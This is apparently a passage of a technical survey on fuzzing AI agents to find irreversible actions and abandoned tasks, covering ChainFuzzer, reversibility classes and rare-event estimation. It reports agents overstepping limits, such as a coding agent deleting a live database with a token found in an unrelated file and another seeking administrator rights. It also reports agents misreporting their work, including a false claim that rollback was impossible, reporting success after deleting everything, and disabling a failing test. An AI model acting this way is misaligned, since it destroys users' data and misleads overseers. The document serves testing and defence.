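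To make an agent follow a known chain, ChainFuzzer first has a language model write a request that describes the steps. It then runs the agent and finds where the trajectory diverges from the chain. For example, the agent might try to run a file it never created, or pass a tool the file's text when the tool needs its location. A model describes the problem and edits only the corresponding part of the request. ChainFuzzer repeats this until the agent completes the chain five times in a row or the budget runs out.

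To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues ran the first and the repaired request for each of the 200 chains ten times:

| | First request | Repaired request |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that completed the chain | 27.05% | 95.45% |
| Chains completed five times in a row | 9.5% | 92.5% |

The improvement is too large to be luck. The table also shows that success depends heavily on the request. If every first request had the same 27% chance of success in each run, only about one chain in 700 would succeed five times in a row. Almost one in ten did, so some requests must have worked nearly every time while many others rarely did. Repairing a bad request is therefore more useful than running it again.

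Wu and colleagues compared the repaired requests only with first drafts, so the experiment doesn't show that the trajectory made repair work. A fairer test would also let a model write several new drafts without seeing the trajectory, using the same number of runs, and keep the best one.

The full ChainFuzzer system confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 agents, and 302 of these vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. Without the repair step, it confirmed 96, or 26% of the full total. That is close to the 27% success rate of runs with unrepaired requests, so most of the loss probably came from agents not following the chain. Without the multi-tool chains, it confirmed 63, the same as the number of single-tool vulnerabilities.

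These totals aren't comparable with AgentFuzz's 34. ChainFuzzer reported 365 vulnerabilities in at most 199 sink tools, so many must share a sink tool with others, and fixing one function could remove several. Wu and colleagues also ran the agents on a newer model, GPT-5.1.

The repair step doesn't need a control-flow graph, because it compares the tools the agent used with the tools it should have used. It does need the right sequence in advance. ChainFuzzer gets that sequence by working backwards from a sink, which an abandoned task doesn't have.

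## Defining irreversible actions and abandoned tasks as targets

Destroyed data and abandoned tasks have no sink to work backwards from, so the tester has to define each target as a condition on what happened during the run and on the state of the environment afterwards.

### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) was working in a test copy of the software when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. The deletion took a single request, and the volume turned out to hold the live database. The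 resulting outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

It is hard to say whether this deletion was irreversible. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had lost a volume. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee told that customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Only deletions made in the web dashboard could be undone, within 48 hours. Yet Railway did restore PocketOS's data. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the backups still existed, although the request had made them look unavailable. Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to requests like the agent's.

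An action is irreversible if nothing available in the environment can undo its effect. This depends on which means of recovery count. PocketOS, for example, could not restore the volume on its own, but Railway could. A tester therefore has to list the permitted means before the search starts.

The agent's own report can't replace that list. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted data from a live database and told the user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). Agents also make the opposite error. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, describes an instruction to archive one file and then delete a whole documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, and reported success.

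### Calls, effects and lost replies

A tool call and its effect are different events. In another *AgentAbstain* case, Gemini 3 Flash tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the account held too little money. This run reached the target if the target is a call to the transfer tool, but not if it is money leaving the account. An oracle for irreversible actions should check the effect, so the test account needs enough money for the transfer to go through.

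An action can also take effect without the agent finding out. Suppose an agent orders a part, the shop records the order, and the reply gets lost. If the agent tries again, it may buy the part twice. If it assumes that every unanswered order went through, it will sometimes be wrong. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) measured how such faults affect the receiver's records.

Xu collected 96 responses from language models in 24 constructed cases, then replayed them, without running a model, through the software that carries out an agent's tool calls. The calls went to a small database with three operations: adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and moving a case to its next stage if it was still at the expected one. Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes before and after the effect, lost replies and repeated deliveries, in 7,513 trials on Windows and as many on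 Linux. The oracle was a separate record of what the database had done.

The full version of the software gave each action a fixed identifier, and the database carried out each identifier only once. This is idempotency: repeating a request has no further effect. The software also kept a ledger of its actions. After a crash, it checked the database to find out whether the interrupted action had happened, a step called reconciliation. These are the main results on each platform:

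| Outcome | Full version | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect after a crash or repeated delivery | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each of three simpler versions |
| Duplicated effect after a lost or delayed reply | 0 of 100 | 66 of 100 in each simpler version |
| Action reported as complete that never happened | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 without the ledger |
| Effect with no final entry in the ledger | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the ledger |
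| Successful recovery | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the ledger |
| Unknown outcome after a crash that followed the effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

The last row explains the title of Xu's paper. The version without reconciliation still had identifiers and never duplicated an effect, but it couldn't determine whether any of the interrupted actions had happened. Idempotency makes a second request harmless but doesn't reveal whether the first one worked. The software could resend the request and get some information from the reply, but that is also a way of checking with the database.

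The duplication rates are weak evidence about real systems. After lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions duplicated all 66 alerts and ticket updates but none of the 34 case moves, because the database rejected a second move. The 66% rate is therefore the share of operations in the test that had no such check. With its safeguards, the full version handled about one seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one, and it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved when injected faults interfered with saving its evidence.

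The separate record at the receiving end is the useful part of this design for a fault search. An oracle that counted the agent's calls or relied on the software's own ledger would have misjudged many of these trials. But a duplicate doesn't always cause a loss, since updating a ticket twice can leave it with the same contents as updating it once. A second order, however, costs money until someone cancels it.

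### Degrees of undoing

In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state, according to *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls. This leaves no place for a payment that the seller refunds minus a fee. *Revisable by Design* (2026) therefore adds a class of compensable actions, which have no exact inverse but allow a further action that leaves things in an acceptable state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes. The examples in the last column are illustrations:

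| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a file |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Deleting a private file that has a backup |
| R2, compensable | A known step leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | A payment with a guaranteed refund; a duplicated order that the shop will cancel |
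| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Deleting a database that only the host can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Deleting the only copy of a file; sending a confidential message to an outsider |

A message to an outsider stays in R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy, because deleting it doesn't make the recipient forget it.

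By these criteria, the PocketOS deletion belongs in R3, because the earlier data still existed but neither the agent nor PocketOS could restore it without Railway's help. A search that accepted only R4 effects would have missed this incident, even though the outage lasted 30 hours and customers arrived for cars whose bookings the rental firms couldn't find. The tester has to choose the lowest level that counts as a target, and may want a separate threshold for how much harm an effect does before anyone undoes it.

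*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines user reports of agents harming files. Among the reports that make clear whether recovery was possible, 40% describe permanent loss and another 29% describe recovery that took substantial effort. The share of permanent losses among all accidents may be lower, because people who lose data for good are probably more likely to report it.

A tool's name doesn't determine its class. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools with the help of AI. When Sufi later rated 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. One reason a name isn't enough is that the same action can have different effects in different software. In their experiments, they typed text into a simple form, closed the browser tab and reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer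 editor was lost in all three.

Undoing an action can also cause a new loss. In one test, an agent edited a file, and then someone else changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the second person's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes removed only the agent's edit. An oracle that only checks whether the original file is back would count restoring the saved copy as a perfect recovery.

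### An oracle over the environment

These distinctions suggest the following procedure for irreversible actions:

```
1  save the environment's state and list what must survive
2  run the agent with the fault schedule
3  compare the final state and the log of effects with the list
4  on a copy, try the permitted recovery steps for each loss
5  if a loss remains, the run reached the target
```

For a deleted file, step 4 restores the backup and compares the contents, including anything other people added later. For a payment, it requests a refund and checks the cost against a limit. If the agent placed two orders when the user wanted one, step 4 tries to cancel the extra order. A message to an outsider has no recovery step, so an entry in the mail server's log is enough.

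This procedure is a design, but benchmarks already use parts of it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents 150 tasks, each with one hidden test that checks whether the agent did the job and another that checks for a particular harm. Both tests examine the files and settings the agent leaves behind. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another and still works when run again. An agent met this requirement by emptying the second file, which the user had not asked it to change.

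Four agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed 95% of the tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm. The researchers picked tasks on which weaker agents had already caused harm, so these figures don't estimate how often agents cause it in ordinary work. The harm tests are also imperfect, as human reviewers judged only 21 of the 25 tasks they checked to be valid.

The researchers found the tasks with a search that resembles fuzzing. A language model made a small change to an ordinary task and wrote a harm test, an agent attempted the task, and the model used the result to make its next change. When GPT-5.5 proposed the changes, 21% of the searches succeeded on the first attempt and 71% within five. Five unguided attempts would also have succeeded more often than one, so the increase doesn't show how much the feedback helped.

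Checking only the final state misses some effects. Chen, Wei and colleagues point out that an agent could give everyone access to a file and later restore the old permissions, leaving a final state that looks clean. If someone copied the file in between, the disclosure is irreversible. Step 3 therefore needs a log as well. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a benchmark of actions that users never authorised, requires logging every channel through which such an action could occur.

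Many unwanted changes can be reversed. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of runs on file-management tasks. If the project's version history contains the old files, the recovery step would restore most of them, so the oracle would not count those runs.

### Four ways to end without success

An abandoned task is a run in which the agent stops while the goal is unmet but still achievable. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max had a research task that involved forming and testing a hypothesis. The model wrote the hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and ready for the next instruction, and ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds without writing any experiment code.

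Other runs also end with the goal unmet, and a useful oracle has to tell them apart:

| Outcome | Could the goal still be met? | How the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned task | Yes | The agent stops |
| Justified stop | No | The agent stops and reports the obstacle |
| False claim of success | Yes or no | The agent stops and reports that it has finished |
| Exhausted budget | Yes or no | The time or step limit ends the run |

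A false claim made while the goal was still attainable also fits the definition of an abandoned task. It should have its own label because the user is less likely to notice it, and because the remedy may be a better final check instead of more persistence.

The goal check alone can't distinguish between the first two rows. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) formally defines premature termination as stopping when the last output doesn't meet the required end conditions. Under that definition, an agent that stops and correctly reports an obstacle it can't overcome counts as having terminated prematurely.

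*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImpasseBench, a benchmark that does separate them. The researchers injected 12 kinds of obstacle into 102 software repair tasks. Some obstacles clear when the agent tries again, such as a sandbox that fails twice and then works. Others need outside help, such as source code in a folder that the agent has no permission to change. For each lasting obstacle, the researchers defined what the agent must observe before it has enough evidence to stop. In one run with a locked folder, Gemini 3.5 Flash had that evidence by step 5. But it kept trying to write to the folder, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

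### Proof that the goal was attainable

The most direct proof is a reference run that meets the goal under the same fault:

```
abandoned task =  the agent ended the run
                  and the goal check fails
                  and a reference run meets the goal
                      under the same fault schedule
```

A successful run without the fault isn't enough to show that an agent was wrong to abandon a task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, pair each of 250 faulty runs with a clean run on the same input, which works well for their purpose of diagnosing the fault. But if the fault disables the only tool that can book a flight, the agent has good reason to stop even though the clean run succeeds.

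*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a clean run, repeats it with one altered tool response, and can then repeat it again with the same fault and a possible fix, such as automatic retries. With retries, the weakest of five agents went from passing three of ten timeout tests to passing all ten. However, an agent passes a timeout test if it acknowledges the failure and invents nothing, so a pass doesn't prove that it completed the task. The third run could show that the agent completed the task if it also had to satisfy a goal check.

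The reference run has to be as difficult as the original, with the same permissions and budget, and it shouldn't reach the goal through an irreversible action that the agent was right to avoid. If the fault schedule breaks the third search call and the reference run makes only two, the fault never occurs. It is safer to require that the fault occur in the reference run, or to define it as a lasting condition such as "the search tool is down for the first ten minutes".

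A reference run from the beginning proves only that the goal was attainable at the start. By the time it stops, the agent may have deleted a file it needed or used up most of its steps. To show that the agent could still have finished, the tester can save the environment when the agent stops and have a script or another agent continue from there with the remaining budget.

In a separate experiment, Chen, Zhao and colleagues similarly used a script that removed the obstacle when an agent asked for help and let the agent continue with its saved work. With reminders about the evidence it had collected, Qwen3-Coder-30B asked for help more often, and its success rate after such repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Because the script removed the obstacle, these successes show that the tasks were attainable with help, but not that the earlier stops were premature.

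A failed reference run does not show that the task was impossible, since a better agent might have succeeded. The oracle should leave such a case undecided. To confirm that an agent was justified in stopping, the tester has to build the obstacle so that no permitted action can remove it.

### How often agents stop early

Agents often stop well before their budget runs out. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) found that 65.6% of runs on AutoLab, a benchmark of long tasks, ended because the agent stopped, at a median of 32% of the budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped at a median of 21%, while some other models typically used all of it. Agents tended to stop right after submitting work, even when recent results were still improving. These figures measure unused budget, and an agent that submits good work early hasn't necessarily abandoned the task.

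*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), in which agents build whole software projects, has a different measure. It counts an early termination when the agent declares itself finished in fewer than 100 turns, and a non-finish when the agent never declares itself finished:

| Model | Early termination | Non-finish |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% |

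GPT-5 often stopped to ask whether it should proceed, with no user there to answer. This is closer to abandoning the task than declaring success early is, but the benchmark classifies it as a non-finish. The rates are also out of date because the models are from 2025.

ImpasseBench has the best evidence on attainability, and its agents rarely gave up too soon. Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave the agents a tool for requesting human help and found ten premature stops in roughly 1,600 runs with temporary faults, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. In all ten runs, the agent stopped without changing any code, although the sandbox would have worked on the next try. This count covers only two simple faults in short repair tasks, so abandonment may be more common elsewhere.

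Excessive persistence was much more common. When an obstacle needed outside help and the agents had no tool for requesting it, they made an average of 38.9 more calls after collecting enough evidence to stop, and 34.0% of runs used all 80 steps. Giving the agents a tool for requesting help reduced the share of runs that used every step to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request, such as guessing an administrator password, from 3.89% to 0.68%. All the unsafe requests came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

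Reducing one of the two target outcomes can therefore make the other more likely. Training or prompting an agent never to give up might reduce abandoned tasks but increase destructive workarounds. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume while trying to work around a credential problem. A tester who changes an agent to fix one outcome should search for the other again.

### An event and an absence

An irreversible action is an event that the run's log can record. Once the log records the loss of a file's only copy, nothing later can change the result, so the fuzzer can end the run early to save time. The log also records which faults came before the loss.

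A task counts as abandoned if the run ends without the event that would complete it. An agent that has done nothing useful for 50 steps may still finish on the 51st, so the fuzzer has to wait until the agent stops. It can end a run early only if the agent has already met the goal in a way that later steps can't undo. LTL-Fuzzer had a similar problem with replies that a server never sends. Agent runs at least have a definite end, provided the tester defines it. If an agent asks whether to proceed, a simulated user has to answer before the oracle can treat the agent's inactivity as a stop.

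Some actions become irreversible only if nobody cancels them in time. Under Railway's new rule, for example, a deletion becomes final after 48 hours unless someone cancels it. The test environment then needs a clock that the tester can move forward, and the oracle has to check whether the agent or a simulated user cancelled the deletion before the deadline.

The difference also affects how long a search takes. Ordinary software can quickly check a destructive run by comparing two states and perhaps attempting recovery. Checking a suspected abandonment takes at least one reference run of the agent, unless the tester has a scripted solution, and several more if the first reference run fails. At the two and a half minutes per run that Iannillo and colleagues needed, five reference runs would add more than 12 minutes to a single candidate. The fuzzer should therefore run the goal check first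 and do reference runs only for candidates that fail it, reusing a successful reference run whenever the same task and fault schedule recur from the same state.

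## Estimating how close an agent run came to an outcome

To decide which fault schedules to develop further, a directed search for agent outcomes needs its own measure of how close each missed run came. Suppose the target is an agent permanently deleting a company's live database after a credential error, and three runs miss it:

1. The agent reports the error and stops.
2. The agent finds a token that can delete live data but doesn't use it.
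3. The agent finds the token, looks up the live storage volume, and asks the user whether to delete it.

Run 3 seems closest, but there is no control-flow graph to confirm it. These estimates could replace graph distance:

| Estimate | What it needs | Extra cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps remaining | A graph of tools and states | Almost none |
| Robustness of a formula | A formula and measured values | Almost none |
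| Repeated continuation | Saved states of the agent and its environment | Many partial runs |
| Trained predictor | Past runs with known outcomes | Little, after training |
| The agent model's own probabilities | Access to token probabilities | About one pass of the model |
| A language model's score | The trajectory | One model call |

AgentFuzz already steers mainly by a language model's score, but it can compare each run with a known call chain. For outcomes without a sink, steering by any of these estimates is still only a proposed design. Most of the evidence for the estimates comes from other uses, such as monitoring agents and measuring rare failures.

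### Steps remaining

The measure most similar to AFLGo's distance uses a graph of situations instead of basic blocks. The tester describes each situation by a few true-or-false facts and draws an arrow from one situation to another if a single tool call could change the first into the second. The run's distance is the fewest calls needed to reach the target from any situation in the run.

A simpler version counts unmet preconditions. The deletion requires a suitable token, the volume's identifier and a delete request, so the three runs above score 3, 2 and 1. The count doesn't require access to the model and is easy to check by hand.

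The graph can easily be wrong, though. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, a route that a graph of the agent's official permissions would have left out. Conversely, if an agent has a general tool, such as one that runs any system command, almost every outcome is one call away, and the distance no longer distinguishes between runs.

Counting steps also ignores how likely the agent is to take them. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) adds probabilities to such a graph. Its monitor describes an agent's state by true-or-false conditions and counts how often recorded runs move from one state to another. In a household example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on in the next state 31 times, so that transition gets a probability of 16.85%. The monitor uses the probabilities of all the transitions to calculate the chance that the agent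 will stay safe.

For example, this chance is 0.86 if the agent plans to leave the kitchen with the stove on. That is below the chosen limit of 0.9, so ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt. In simulated household tasks, these warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, but the agent completed only 80.4% as many tasks as it did without them.

A fault search could use these probabilities to distinguish between two situations that are both two steps from a deletion. If the agent takes the two steps with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the chance of a deletion is 0.2. If the first probability is 0.02 instead, the chance is 0.008.

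The calculation assumes that only the current facts matter. An agent whose user has just told it never to touch live data therefore gets the same score as one without that instruction, unless the tester adds the instruction as a fact. But each added yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so ten facts give up to 1,024, and each state needs its own data.

The probabilities of rare moves are also hard to estimate. ProbGuard normally adds one imaginary observation to every permitted move so that it doesn't treat unseen moves as impossible. If a state has 184 real observations and four permitted moves, a move that never happened gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.5%. For a rare deletion, the estimated probability would come almost entirely from the added observation.

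The graph is little help in estimating how close a run came to being abandoned, since an agent can stop at any point. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives agents a "quit" action that ends the task immediately. This makes stopping easy to record, but stopping is still one step away from every state. Facts such as "every tool tried so far has failed" might help, but only recorded runs can show whether they make stopping more likely.

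### How far the values were from a limit

Some outcomes depend on quantities, such as money spent or records deleted. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, give formulas in temporal logic a numerical value instead of only true or false. The value, called robustness, measures how far a run was from changing the verdict. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The usual rules are simple:

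```
x is above c:       x − c
not A:              −A
A and B:            the smaller of the two values
A or B:             the larger of the two values
always A:           the smallest value of A during the run
at some point A:    the largest value of A during the run
```

If an account must always hold more than $100, a run's robustness is its lowest balance minus 100. A run with a lowest balance of $400 has a robustness of 300, and one with a lowest balance of $130 has 30, so the second came closer to breaking the rule. A run in which the balance fell to $80 has a robustness of −20 and broke the rule.

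Engineers use robustness to test control systems such as those in cars. A search program keeps changing the inputs to lower the robustness, and a negative value means it has found a violation. This method, called falsification, is close to directed fuzzing with robustness as the distance. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) cites work that applied the S-TaLiRo tool to automotive control software. AgentDoS's measure of memory and disk use provides similar guidance for agents.

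Combining quantities is harder. Suppose a payment becomes irreversible if it exceeds $500 and nobody cancels it for 48 hours. Two runs miss both limits:

| | Payment | Cancelled after | Robustness in dollars and hours | Robustness in dollars and days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | $480 | 18 hours | smaller of −20 and −30 = −30 | smaller of −20 and −1.25 = −20 |
| Run B | $475 | 46 hours | smaller of −25 and −2 = −25 | smaller of −25 and −0.08 = −25 |

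Run B is closer to the target if time is measured in hours, but run A is closer if it is measured in days, so the tester has to put the quantities on a common scale, for instance by dividing each by its limit. Taking the smaller value also hides progress on the other condition.

Many irreversible actions, such as deleting a file, either happen or don't, so they have no natural quantity for measuring how close a run came. Time can sometimes provide one. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) describes time robustness, which measures how far events could shift in time without changing whether the specification is met. For agents, the unit could be a step. If an agent makes a backup at step 12 and deletes the original at step 13, it comes within one step of a permanent loss. Yet making a backup just before deleting something is good practice, so a small margin doesn't always mean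 the agent was careless.

Robustness also describes only the present and doesn't forecast. Wang and Wei compared ProbGuard with REDriver, a driving monitor that warns when robustness falls below a set margin. In one simulated collision, ProbGuard gave 12.57 to 38.66 seconds of warning, depending on its threshold, and REDriver gave 0.58 to 1.71 seconds. In another scenario, both gave 15.84 seconds at REDriver's strictest setting. The two thresholds use different scales, so stricter settings may explain part of the gap. The driving software wasn't a language model.

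When an agent abandons a task, a formula can measure how much of the goal was missing when it stopped, such as one test out of ten. But a run that nearly completed its task wasn't necessarily close to being abandoned. If a run finished late, the agent could have almost given up, or it could have worked carefully.

### Continuing from a saved state

A more direct estimate is to save the run at some point, let the agent continue from there many times, and count how often it reaches the target. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) uses the same kind of probability to find the actions that lead to success. For a harmful target, it becomes:

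```
h(s)    = chance of reaching the target from state s
q(s, a) = the same chance if the agent's next action is a
h(s)    = average of q(s, a) over the actions the agent may take
```

Suppose that after finding the token in run 2, the agent asks the user for help 90% of the time and tries the token 10% of the time. If the chance of a deletion is 0.01 after asking and 0.3 after trying the token, h is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.039. Trying the token contributes 0.03 of that total, even though it is the less common action.

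This estimate works for both outcomes without a graph or a formula. For an abandoned task, each continuation runs until the agent stops, and the oracle then checks whether the task was still attainable.

Replaying an agent run from a saved state requires restoring everything that could affect the agent. *Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agent state, has to cover local files and remote services and keep both consistent with the agent's context. If the tester restores the database but not the mail server, the agent may find a reply to a message it hasn't sent yet. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses this method for robots in a simulator, found that replays matched in everything it observed, but it could not confirm that hidden parts of the simulator's state were the same.

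The robot method uses four continuations for each candidate action. If the true chance of reaching the outcome were 3.9%, all four would miss about 85% of the time, so the estimate would usually be zero. A hundred continuations would give an estimate of roughly 4%, plus or minus 2 percentage points. If each took two and a half minutes, as in Iannillo and colleagues' runs, scoring that one state would take more than four hours.

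In *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by searching a tree of possible continuations. Their system, BOA, expands the model's output four tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and drops branches that are too unlikely. It estimates the safety of an unfinished branch by generating five short continuations, which a language model judges. BOA explores widely at first, then concentrates on the branches that look most dangerous.

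On 72 prompts, BOA found unsafe runs that the standard test missed because that test follows only the model's most likely output. BOA averaged 122 to 358 seconds per prompt, depending on the model. The models had 8 to 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Lin and colleagues define their safety score as a probability, but in the experiments they describe it as the share of explored trajectories that the judge considered safe. Since BOA is designed to explore dangerous branches, that share is not the chance that an ordinary run will be safe.

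### Multilevel splitting

When the outcome is rare, most runs continued from an early state never reach it. Multilevel splitting divides the route to the outcome into stages and restarts runs from the furthest states reached. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) applies the method to neural networks and traces it to Kahn and Harris in 1951.

Suppose the deletion has three stages, each with 100 runs:

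| Stage | Starting points | Runs that get there |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finds a token that can delete live data | 100 fresh runs | 20 |
| It uses the token to look up the live volume | 20 saved states, 5 runs each | 10 |
| It permanently deletes the volume | 10 saved states, 10 runs each | 25 |

The estimated probability is the product of the three shares:

```
0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005
```

The relative error is the typical size of the error divided by the true probability. For n independent runs with success probability p, its square is (1 − p)/(np). In the ideal case, the squares for the three stages approximately add up:

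```
splitting:      0.8/(100 × 0.2) + 0.9/(100 × 0.1) + 0.75/(100 × 0.25)
                = 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.16
                relative error = √0.16 = 0.4

300 full runs:  0.995/(300 × 0.005) = 0.66
                relative error = √0.66 = about 0.8
```

Direct testing would need about 1,240 full runs to match an error of 0.4. A set of 300 full runs has a 22% chance of producing no deletions.

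This calculation assumes that the runs within each stage are independent and that their starting states are typical of all the ways to reach that stage. But ten copies of one saved state share the same history. Suppose a quarter of the states in the last stage always lead to a deletion and the others never do. Running each state ten times then gives no more information than running it once, so the last stage contributes 0.3 instead of 0.03, and the relative error rises to about 0.66. This is still better than 300 direct runs, but by a much smaller margin.

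*Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) notes that splitting doesn't require changing the model, which would make it suitable for an agent that the tester can only run. But the tester still has to choose the stages and be able to save and restore states. If looking up the volume is one of the stages, splitting misses runs in which the agent deletes the database without looking up the volume first.

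Unmet preconditions are a natural way to define stages, but their scores are coarse, and the resulting ties are a problem when an algorithm chooses the levels automatically. If the algorithm tries to keep the best 20 of 100 runs and 60 share the top score, it has to keep all 60 or choose among them arbitrarily. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which estimates how often prompts produce extreme responses, warns that such ties can bias the estimate at each level.

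Abandoned tasks may not have stages. In the premature stops on ImpasseBench, the agents gave up after a temporary fault without changing any code. Repeating the run from the fault onward would be simpler than looking for steps between the fault and the stop.

### Measuring rare behaviour in language models

Recent experiments have applied these ideas to language models, though mostly to single outputs and not to agents using tools. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used splitting on models with one, two and four layers to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the model's first choice. The probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

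Older methods that searched over input text often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Another method, which recombines parts of the model's internal activity as if they were independent, avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was more accurate in two of the three models and almost tied in the third. The recombining method could do better when underestimates counted more. Underestimates should probably count more for a fuzzer too, since it may never return to a schedule that scored zero.

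*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling. The method alters the model's weights so that the event happens more often, then counts each occurrence for less to correct for the change. If the event becomes 200 times as likely, each occurrence counts as 1/200. With 20 occurrences in 100 runs of the altered model, the event's estimated probability under the original model is 20/100 × 1/200 = 0.001.

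For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation used for training. The events in that test were simple, defined by which tokens appeared in the output. The models tested, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters, are also far weaker than those that run current agents.

The altered model can miss some of the routes to an event. If an agent can delete data in two equally likely ways and the alteration encourages only one, most samples will give an estimate of half the true probability. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend a search signal that gives every route to the event a high score, even if some harmless runs also score highly. For a destructive deletion that needs special permissions, they suggest rewarding any run that issues the delete command, including failed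 attempts, which the oracle can reject later. The same principle is useful for a fault search, because the search may never find a route it neglects, whereas a false lead only wastes some runs.

They also explain why the ideal score, the chance of eventually reaching the event, can't simply be calculated. At the start of a run, that chance is the probability the tester wants to know. Calculating it exactly requires summing over all possible continuations, and GPT-2 Small has about 10^47 possible sequences of just ten tokens.

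Searching by small changes can miss rare outcomes. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) presents a framework for finding and studying rare outputs. One method from this work makes local changes to outputs, guided by a score. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it never produced events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000. The method resembles fuzzing, so a useful score may not be enough if the outcome is far from anything the search has already found.

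*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the worst case from smaller tests by measuring how likely each query is to produce a behaviour and extending the trend among the most dangerous queries. Suppose the top 1% of queries each have a probability of at least 10^−6, and the top 0.1% at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the minimum rises to 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for the top 0.01% and to about 1.7% for the top 0.001%.

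Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also forecast how likely a model was to choose power-seeking and other misaligned actions, with an average error of 5 percentage points. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, and the model might behave differently with real tools.

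A tester could use the same method to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000 random fault schedules. The method would not apply directly to schedules that a fuzzer has improved by mutation, because it assumes that the small test and the large one draw from the same distribution.

### Predicting the outcome from a partial run

A predictor learns from past runs which early signs come before the outcome. *Dream2Discern* (2026) defines the task so that the predictor receives the starting context and everything up to the current step, but not the later steps, the final length or the outcome. To score a completed run that missed the outcome, a fuzzer could apply the predictor after every step and use the highest result, so that a close approach early in the run still counts.

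Accuracy figures for such predictors can be misleading. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen failure than to a randomly chosen success. A perfect predictor scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks, each tried ten times. The agent solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs, but it can't distinguish failures from successes within either task.

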